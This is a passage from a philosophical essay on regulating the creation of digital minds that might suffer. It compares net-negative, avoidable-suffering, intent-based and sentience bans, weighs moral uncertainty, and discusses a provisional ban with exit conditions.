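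The net-negative rule needs no exemption for most parents, at least if Benatar is wrong about how bad ordinary lives are. But it allows pain that does nobody any good. If a programming mistake would give a digital mind six months of pain in an otherwise happy life of 60 years, an engineer could legally leave the mistake in, though correcting it before starting the program would take only five minutes. If a year of happiness counts as much as a year of suffering, it would even be legal to create a mind with 60 years of happiness and 59 of suffering. Bostrom and Shulman's much stricter standard would forbid this, since the mind would spend barely half its time above the zero point.

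Companies could also compensate for bad treatment with very little computing time. Suppose a digital mind does two years of miserable work and its owner then gives it three years of equally intense pleasure, making its life net-positive overall. At a thousand times human speed, those three years would take about 26 hours to run. The mind would be better off than with the misery alone, but it is hard to accept that a day of extra computing should give a company permission to make a mind miserable for two years.

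Officials couldn't enforce the rule just by asking digital minds whether they were glad to exist because, as Bostrom and Shulman warn, developers could engineer the answer.

In rare cases, the net-negative rule could also leave people with no acceptable legal option. Pummer imagines that you can create either Amy, with 60 years of suffering and no happiness, or Bobby, with 60 years of suffering and 50 years of happiness. Creating nobody would be catastrophic for a great many existing people. It seems clear to Pummer that you should create Bobby, but the rule would forbid creating either of them because both lives are net-negative, so it would need an exception for emergencies.

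### If designers can always remove pain

The avoidable-suffering rule would require the engineer to correct the programming mistake. It would restrict parents fairly little, since they can rarely choose a child who will suffer less, but a developer can change a digital mind's design. If an equally good design without pain were always available, creating any digital mind that suffered would break the rule, so for digital minds it would have the same effect as the any-suffering rule.

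No one knows whether such designs are possible. In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman (2020) look for ways to keep whatever practical advantages consciousness has without the suffering. They acknowledge that there is no comprehensive theory of conscious suffering, which makes it hard to know what designers would have to remove. Emma, the brain model that Bradley and Saad imagine, would be an especially difficult case. Her developers base her on scans of thousands of human brains, and the processes that produce pain in a human brain may also help it learn, pay attention or care about other people.

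Even if a painless mind worked perfectly, its life might not be as good. Suppose a digital mind loses its closest friend, and its designers could have made it unable to grieve. People who think a good life consists of pleasant experiences will say the mind would have been better off without the grief. Others think grief is part of loving someone and may say the mind's life would have been worse without it. Lawmakers could agree on the wording of the avoidable-suffering rule and still disagree about whether it forbids creating minds that grieve.

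The rule may also be too strict when two lives are equally good. In another of Pummer's cases, you can create Amy with 60 years of happiness and no suffering, or the same Amy with 61 years of happiness and 1 year of suffering. If the extra year of happiness exactly makes up for the year of suffering, Pummer thinks you may choose either life. The avoidable-suffering rule would forbid the longer one. Lawmakers could instead forbid a life with avoidable suffering only when the alternative life is better, but then a developer could include a great deal of suffering as long as it came with enough extra happiness.

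Lawmakers would also have to decide when an alternative counts as available. A painless design might cost ten times as much, or nobody might have discovered it yet. Butlin and Lappas argue in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* that research could find out what causes pleasure and suffering in particular kinds of conscious systems, which would help people design systems that suffer less. But each discovery would make more suffering avoidable, and so illegal, which could give companies a reason not to pay for the research. The law could counter this by judging companies on what they would have known if they had investigated properly, as courts judge doctors by what a careful doctor would have known.

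### Intended and foreseen suffering

Under the principle of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). In a standard example, a doctor gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that the dose may shorten the patient's life. Many people think this is permissible, but that it would be wrong to kill the patient to end the pain.

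Suppose two companies create digital minds. One builds a mind to translate documents, knowing that the design will make the mind miserable. The other builds a mind as a character in a video game, because players will pay more if the character's terror is real. If both minds stopped suffering and nothing else changed, the translation company would still have its translations and might even be relieved, but the game company would lose what it was selling. The intent rule therefore forbids what the game company does, because it uses suffering as a means, but allows the translation company to carry on, because it only accepts suffering as a side effect.

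This seems far too lenient to the translation company. Bostrom and Shulman want to avoid treating digital minds as people treat animals on factory farms, and most of the suffering on those farms is a side effect. Farmers crowd pigs together to save money, not to distress them. If digital minds suffer on a large scale, it will probably be for similar reasons. Bradley and Saad's company doesn't set out to make Emma suffer either. It adjusts her by trial and error, and for the equivalent of about a million years her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis.

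In its traditional form, the principle of double effect excuses a harmful side effect only if the good that people are trying to achieve is important enough to make up for the harm. The intent rule leaves this condition out. If lawmakers added it, the translation company would have to show that its translations were worth a mind's misery, which would be very difficult. But officials would then have to weigh benefits against suffering, and avoiding that was one attraction of the intent rule.

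It can also be hard to say what somebody intends. Suppose a developer trains a digital mind with penalties that hurt. The developer might say that the penalties were only meant to change the mind's behavior and the pain was a side effect. That is reasonable if the penalties would work equally well without being felt. But if the mind learns *because* it hurts, the pain is the means of training it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, in which a harm is so closely connected to what someone intends that calling it unintended seems like a trick.

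In other cases the intent rule may be too strict. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the principle as applying to grave harms, such as causing death, and describes traditional Catholic applications as allowing no exceptions for harm used as a means. The intent rule extends this prohibition to all suffering. It would forbid a developer to give a robot a mild sense of pain so that it would pull its hand out of a fire. The pain is a means, but it protects the robot, much as pain protects children. Lawmakers could allow this by forbidding only suffering that a creator uses to benefit someone other than the being that suffers.

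Under Bostrom and Shulman's principle about entertainment, a digital actor who is doing well may play a character in pain, as human actors do. But the performance should not be allowed if it creates a second mind inside the actor and that mind really suffers, even if the actor feels fine.

### A million minds

These rules are harder to apply when nobody can be sure how a mind's life will go. Suppose a company wants to create a million digital minds, and each has a 1% risk of being miserable. If the risks are independent, about 10,000 will be miserable, almost certainly between 9,500 and 10,500.

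But a company may prefer to make copies. Bradley and Saad expect advanced AI systems to take far more computing power to develop than to run, so a company could profit by developing one and selling its services on a large scale. If the million minds are identical and live in identical conditions, a flaw that makes one miserable will make them all miserable.

| | A million different minds | A million identical copies |
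|---|---|---|
| Average number of miserable minds | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that at least one is miserable | Practically 100% | 1% |
| Chance that all are miserable | Practically zero | 1% |

A law that limited the risk to each mind would treat the two projects alike. A limit of 2% would allow both, and a limit of 0.5% would allow neither. A law that limited the risk from a whole project could allow one and forbid the other, depending on which outcome it was meant to prevent. A ban on any project that would probably create at least one miserable mind would allow the copies but not the different minds. A ban on any project with more than a 0.1% chance of creating 100,000 miserable minds would allow the different minds but not the copies.

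Forbidding any project that will probably create a miserable mind seems too strict. If each child had a 1% risk of a miserable life, a country with a million births a year would have to stop having children, even if each couple's own risk was acceptable. Limiting the risk of huge failures is more reasonable, but some people will wonder why it matters whether the misery comes all at once, since each mind's risk and the average number of miserable minds are the same either way.

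The best reason to treat the copies differently is that the company can test one first. There is a 1% chance that this copy will be miserable, and if it is, the company can cancel the rest. Testing first reduces the average number of miserable minds from 10,000 to 0.01, so a company that started all million at once would be taking a risk it could easily have avoided. Testing one of the different minds wouldn't help nearly as much, because it would reveal little about the others.

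Testing would work only if the company could tell whether the first copy was miserable. The copies would also have to stay alike, and they might not if they had different users or did different work. A copy that was happy answering questions about gardening might be miserable moderating violent videos. Still, a law could require companies to increase the number of copies gradually and check on them at each stage.

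All this assumes that a million identical miserable minds are worse than one. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. If they share one, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world, which he finds implausible. He also argues that the universe is probably infinite and, if so, almost certainly already contains every possible human brain state. If identical brains shared one experience, nobody in such a universe could ever cause any pain, because it would already exist elsewhere. The only explicit opinion Bostrom found in the literature was from Zuboff, who took the other side and argued that there is only one person in all conscious life.

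Bostrom's view seems much more plausible, but an official might still have trouble counting minds. A computer could contain two of every component and still run only one mind. Bostrom thinks a second experience appears only when the duplicate parts form a separate circuit large enough to support an experience by itself. He also thinks the number of experiences could be a fraction in some cases.

### Should the happy minds count in favor of the project?

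So far, the happy minds have not affected whether a project is legal. If lawmakers added up the happiness and suffering of everyone a project created, the 990,000 happy minds would outweigh the 10,000 miserable ones, assuming the happy lives were about as good as the miserable ones were bad. But a company could then legally create minds it knew would be miserable, as long as it also created enough happy ones. The company would be doing on purpose what the button does to Zara, whose suffering is no less bad for her because Albert is happy.

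If lawmakers ignored the happy minds and required certainty that no mind would be miserable, they would forbid almost any large project. Pummer rejects Different-Lives Antinatalism for this reason.

A compromise ban would judge each mind by what its creator could have known about its prospects. It would allow creating a mind with a 99% chance of a very good life, but not one certain to be miserable, however many happy minds came with it. This would forbid creating Albert and Zara, since anyone pressing that button knows Zara will be miserable. It would allow creating the million different minds, even though about 10,000 of them would be miserable, because nobody could know in advance which ones.

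That difference is less arbitrary than it may seem, because each of the million minds had a good chance of a happy life and Zara never had any, though the suffering is just as real when nobody can predict who will suffer. The compromise would also give companies a reason to avoid finding out which of their minds would be miserable, so, like the avoidable-suffering rule, it would have to require them to investigate properly.

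### Banning suffering or banning sentience

In 2024, Parr set out several options for regulating artificial sentience, including two bans. One would forbid creating artificial sentient beings, at least in the short and medium term. The other would forbid creating artificial suffering but allow artificial minds whose experiences were neutral or pleasant. Parr favors the ban on sentience, but thinks governments should definitely ban artificial suffering even if the broader ban proves impossible.

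The ban on sentience would forbid creating a digital Eve, which none of the four rules would do. As with Metzinger's moratorium, people who hold the procreation asymmetry should find the ban easier to accept than total utilitarians would. It would also cover minds whose suffering was so unlike ours that nobody recognized it, as long as officials could tell that the minds were sentient. Parr cites a Sentience Institute survey in which 69% of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs.

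Parr expects few people to argue for a right to create artificial suffering, and considers a ban on it close to an obvious choice. But Parr describes this ban in two ways. The first would forbid creating beings whose experience is "dominated by suffering", which is close to the net-negative rule and would allow a digital Amy. Parr then goes further than Bostrom and Shulman by proposing that digital minds should spend *no* time below the zero point. This is the any-suffering rule, and it would forbid creating Amy. Most people would probably support a ban on artificial suffering if they were thinking of Zeke, but we can't infer from this what they would want to do about Amy.

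Lawmakers have options between a complete ban and no rules. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* (2026) suggests taxing AI systems according to how many signs they show of being minds that matter morally and how widely companies use them. It also suggests requiring a license for systems above a certain probability of being such minds. Either measure would encourage companies to build AI that was less likely to be able to suffer, without requiring officials to decide how much suffering a good life may contain. But companies might also try to save money by hiding the signs, which would make it harder to protect any minds they had created.

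## Should the rule be permanent while the dispute is open?

A government can raise a tax or tighten a license when it learns that companies are hiding signs of a mind, but nobody could correct a mistake in a permanent rule.

A permanent rule could forbid good lives or permit wrongful ones forever. If lawmakers adopted the any-suffering rule and Pummer is right that happiness can justify suffering in the same life, nobody could ever legally create a digital Amy. If they adopted the net-negative rule and Harman is right about needless suffering, it would always be legal for an engineer to leave in a painful design mistake that would take five minutes to fix.

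The second error always has victims, but how bad the first error is depends partly on the procreation asymmetry. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, notes that defenders of the asymmetry usually think there is no victim when a happy person is never created. On this view, a permanent ban on happy digital minds could still harm existing people, but it wouldn't wrong any of the minds it prevented.

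Total utilitarians could regard the first error as the worst mistake ever made. Thomas imagines a future with 10²⁰ flourishing people. A one-in-a-billion chance of that future is worth 100 billion good lives on average, more than ten times the number of people alive today. So on the total view, even a tiny risk of losing such a future forever would matter more than everyone's present welfare. Lawmakers can't dismiss this by assuming the asymmetry, because the asymmetry is part of the dispute.

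### Weighing theories by confidence

We often avoid an act because it might do great harm. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Julia, who is late for work and could speed around a blind corner. Probably nobody is crossing, but she should still slow down, since hitting someone would be far worse than arriving late. They think we should treat uncertainty about morality in a similar way. For each option, we multiply how good or bad it would be under each theory by our confidence in that theory, and add up the results.

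A simpler method is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a case where this looks reckless. Suppose you are 49% confident that an animal species matters morally, and an act would benefit a person very slightly but harm those animals enormously. The most likely theory allows the act, but a 49% chance of doing something terrible seems too high.

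A ban on creating digital minds would prevent them from suffering, but it carries a moral risk because it could also prevent good lives. MacAskill and his coauthors raised the same kind of risk in response to some philosophers' claim that avoiding meat has no moral risk. On the total view, buying beef could be good if it leads farmers to raise happy cows that would not otherwise have lived.

Suppose lawmakers are deciding whether to permit the creation of minds like Amy, with 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering. They are 30% confident in total utilitarianism and 50% confident in Pummer's view, on which creating Amy is optional. They give the remaining 20% to a stricter view, on which a year of suffering matters 1,000 times as much as a year of happiness. If a year of happiness counts as +1, the scores for creating Amy are:

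| | Confidence | Score | Confidence × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 30% | 60 − 0.5 = +59.5 | +17.85 |
| Pummer's view | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Stricter view | 20% | 60 − 500 = −440 | −88 |

The total is about −70, so they should forbid it.

But the stricter view could equally mean that a year of happiness matters only a thousandth as much as a year of suffering. If we keep a year of suffering at −1, Amy's happiness counts as 0.06 and her suffering as −0.5, for a score of −0.44. The last row then contributes only −0.088 and the total is about +18, so the lawmakers should permit it.

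The only change is in how much is at stake on the stricter view compared with total utilitarianism. Everyone's confidence in each theory is the same, and the stricter view still ranks every pair of options as it did before. We can't work out from the ranking alone whether someone who holds the stricter view cares more about suffering than a total utilitarian does, or less about happiness. Greaves and Ord make the same point about the total and average views in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. Multiplying every score on the average view by a million changes none of its rankings, but it can reverse the result of weighing the two views together.

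One proposed solution is to find something the theories agree about and use it as a common unit. In Amy's case, the unit could be a year of happiness or a year of suffering, and switching between them reverses the answer. Another is to adjust each theory's scores so that they vary equally widely across all possible options. But there are infinitely many possible options, and it isn't clear how much each should count. Some philosophers think these comparisons are impossible.

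Greaves and Ord show that the total view tends to outweigh other views as populations grow, even if we have little confidence in it, because each extra happy person adds to the stakes. The stakes don't grow this way on the average view. This result doesn't settle the choice above in favor of permitting digital minds, even though there could be an enormous number of them, because the stakes on the stricter view grow just as fast. A million Amys would multiply both scores by a million. Greaves and Ord also have some sympathy with readers who would take their result as a reason to reject the method.

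Pummer's view also has no influence on the total, which is odd because the lawmakers think it the most likely of the three. They put half their confidence in a view on which creating Amy is optional, yet the method will nearly always rate one choice as better. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, object to this feature of the method. They would calculate two totals for each option, one for requiring reasons and one for permitting reasons. An option is acceptable if its permitting total is at least as high as the requiring total of every alternative.

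Kaczmarek and Lloyd's proposal can permit an act on the basis of a theory you think is almost certainly false. Suppose an act would create many happy people and one person whose life isn't worth living. You are 99.9% confident that the happy lives give no permitting reason, and 0.1% confident that they give one with a strength of 100,000. Weighted by your confidence, the permitting reason has a strength of about 100. If the requiring reason to do something else has a strength of 10, you may go ahead. Kaczmarek and Lloyd acknowledge that many people would find this reckless.

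### Uncertainty about how lives will go

Even lawmakers who were sure of the asymmetry would need to know how it applies to risky choices, which Thomas's paper addresses. He imagines creating Eve and then tossing a coin. Her life has a welfare of 100 if the coin lands heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge. If we must minimize expected harm, we may not create her, because not creating her can't harm anybody. Thomas thinks this is far too strict. His principle permits but does not require creating people whose lives will be good on average, given the chances, and forbids creating people whose lives will be bad on average.

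He then extends this to groups. In a simplified version of his argument, we can create three people, each with a two-thirds chance of a life at 10 and a one-third chance of a life at −1, and exactly one of them will get the worse life. Each has good prospects, so creating all three should be permissible, even though we know that one life will be slightly bad. If it makes no moral difference which of them has the bad life, creating them should also be permissible when we know who it will be.

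Thomas concludes that good lives can offset bad ones without outweighing them. If the bad lives in a group add up to −20 and the good lives to +15, there is a reason of strength 5 against creating the group. If the good lives add up to +30, that reason disappears, but there is still no requirement to create the group, however happy its members would be.

This makes it permissible to create Albert together with Zara. The compromise ban in the previous section would forbid creating them both, because Zara never had a chance of a good life. Thomas leaves aside concerns about equality, so he doesn't rule out defending the ban on those grounds.

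In Thomas's final example, the future will probably be great, but there is a small chance of extinction and an equally small chance of a "drab" future, in which lives are barely worth living on average and some are bad. People today could do nothing, make a sacrifice to remove the risk of extinction, or make the same sacrifice to replace the drab future with a great one. Thomas applies four versions of the asymmetry, which differ over non-identity cases and over whether creating happy people can justify a cost to existing ones. None requires removing the risk of extinction. But all four permit replacing the drab future, and they make it wrong to do nothing, provided the bad lives in the drab future matter more than the sacrifice.

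Under the asymmetry, the distant future still matters, mainly because of the bad lives it could contain. A permanent rule that let companies create miserable minds could be a disaster on any of these versions. But the asymmetry gives no reason to ban the creation of happy minds. Such a ban would have to be justified by the risk of creating miserable ones by mistake, and that risk may be temporary.

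### A ban with a way out

Bradford Saad, one of the two philosophers who imagined Emma, addresses this question in *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*. His central point is that governments should aim to prevent the creation of digital minds for now, but not forever, because the best reasons for prevention may disappear. Few people currently care about digital minds, and those who do don't know how to treat them well. Making AI safe for humans may also require treating it badly. But people could become more concerned, learn what digital minds need and find safety methods that don't hurt them. If all this happened, Saad expects he would stop favoring prevention.

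A ban of this kind needs exit conditions, which say when it should end. Saad describes four classes:

- **Risk reduction:** the risk of large-scale digital suffering, violations of digital minds' rights or danger to humans has fallen to a low enough level.
- **Technology:** for example, developers can reliably monitor the welfare of digital minds, or there is abundant computing power.
- **Knowledge:** there is enough evidence about which systems are digital minds, what is good for them and whether their lives would be good on average.
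- **Society:** for example, voters support a different approach, or there are institutions that would protect digital minds' basic interests.

He doesn't choose among the possible conditions for ending the ban, though he says lawmakers could combine several. He thinks the conditions should be stricter if ending the ban would be hard to reverse, and that they should depend on what would replace it. A society that planned only to protect digital minds from abuse might need different conditions from one that planned to include them as members. He also wants a way to change the conditions as people learn more.

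Saad admits that someone could defend an absolute ban by extending anti-natalist arguments to digital minds. He adds that people who hold this view might accept a provisional ban as a compromise, because the alternative could be no restrictions at all. Benatar's asymmetry argument would not support an absolute ban, because it doesn't count against creating minds that never suffer.

The conditions about knowledge may be the hardest to satisfy. In *Digital suffering*, Saad and Bradley describe "formidable epistemic obstacles" to solving the problem of suffering in digital minds. If nobody overcomes them, a provisional ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Some of the evidence might also have to come from digital minds. Saad suggests that society may need to create some such minds while it is still deciding, to learn more about them or give them a say.

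Scientific evidence wouldn't be enough to apply the condition about good lives. Even if scientists agreed on exactly how much Amy would enjoy and suffer, philosophers could still disagree about whether her life was good enough to create. Lawmakers would have to choose a standard or require that the lives be good according to several of the main theories.

In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad responds to people who reject prevention because they think a ban is politically impossible. He compares prevention to vaccination, which can be very worthwhile without eliminating a disease. Besides taxes and licenses, he suggests that companies choose the design with fewer signs of a mind when two designs are otherwise equally good. Governments could also require further tests before the release of any system with more than a certain number of signs, so companies that avoided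 those signs could release their products sooner.

In *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*, Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, argued for a halt. A commenter pointed out that stopping only the most advanced systems might lead people to run many more copies of weaker ones, which could increase total suffering if those systems suffered too. Elmore accepted that this was possible but thought the extra time to learn about AI minds would be worth it.

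### What if the ban changes people's values?

Another commenter objected to a long ban from a classical utilitarian point of view. To maintain it, governments, schools and the media would have to keep warning people about the dangers of creating minds. People might become hostile to creating new kinds of life, and stay hostile after the ban ended. If today's values shape the next billion years, that hostility could prevent an enormous number of happy beings from ever existing.

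The delay itself would matter much less than lasting hostility to creating digital minds. If digital minds could otherwise flourish for a million years, a 50-year ban would use up 0.005% of that time. But if the ban also raised the chance that nobody would ever create them by one percentage point, the expected loss from that added risk would be 200 times as great. So the objection depends almost entirely on whether the hostility would last, and the commenter gives no evidence that it would. People have sometimes banned a technology until it was safer without turning against it permanently.

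Elmore replied that she accepts the procreation asymmetry, so she doesn't think failing to create happy minds is wrong. She added that even a classical utilitarian should give great weight to the risk of suffering that nobody can detect. She hopes people will eventually create huge numbers of happy beings, and regrets that a pause now might make this harder. But she sees no responsible way to encourage people to create minds before anyone knows what those minds' lives would be like.

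Allowing digital minds could be just as hard to reverse. A third commenter compared them to animals on factory farms and argued that once powerful AIs were in use everywhere, it would be much harder to stop if their lives turned out to be bad. Customers would depend on them, and companies would have a lot of money to lose.

The same pressure could end a provisional ban too early. Saad warns that developers may exploit loopholes in the definitions and hide the signs of a mind. They would have similar reasons to claim that the exit conditions had been met. He suggests that lawmakers might have to define some conditions by expert agreement, but companies employ many of the experts and control access to the systems. A condition such as "low enough risk" would be especially easy to interpret loosely. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by giving the decision to a body that companies don't fund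 and by making companies prove that ending the ban is safe. They would also need to make the ban easy to restore.

### Three designs

Lawmakers could choose one permanent rule, choose a provisional ban, or permanently forbid only the clearest wrongs and cover the rest with rules that they can revise.

| | One permanent rule | Provisional ban | Narrow core with revisable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it forbids good lives | It forbids them forever | It forbids them until it ends | Lawmakers can correct the outer rules |
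| If it permits wrongful lives | It permits them forever | The danger comes if it ends too soon | Lawmakers can correct the outer rules |
| What commercial pressure could weaken | Only how officials apply it | The whole ban | The outer rules, and how officials apply the core |

A permanent rule offers the best protection against future lawmakers who care less about digital minds. But it would also stop later lawmakers from correcting its mistakes, and each of the four rules already has doubtful implications in some simple cases. Choosing one permanently would make sense only if we expected later generations to be worse judges than we are, or much more corrupt.

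A provisional ban suits people whose main worry is how little we know now. Its weakness is that ending it too early could leave digital minds with no protection, unless lawmakers had already agreed on what would replace it.

The core would need to cover cases that people with very different theories agree about. Benatar, Pummer and total utilitarians would all condemn creating Zeke, who suffers for 60 years, when the alternative is to create nobody and no one else is affected. A core that forbade knowingly creating a mind with a life like his would prevent no good lives. It should not cover every net-negative life, because people who weigh suffering differently disagree about which lives those are. Like the net-negative rule, it would need an exception for emergencies.

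Such a core would have little effect on its own, because companies will rarely set out to create a Zeke. The revisable rules would therefore govern most cases, including Amy's. If those rules became much weaker, the core would still prohibit companies from making minds that they knew were miserable. Its wording would be permanent, but officials would need to update their tests for suffering as the science improved.

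Under any of the three designs, somebody will probably create a digital mind illegally. A commenter on Elmore's post asks whether officials would then delete it, imprison it or freeze it, even though it had no part in the crime. Saad suggests a better answer: a society could stop the creation of further minds and protect those that already exist. He raises this when discussing how a society could return to prevention after trying something else. A permanent ban would have to include permanent protection for existing minds.
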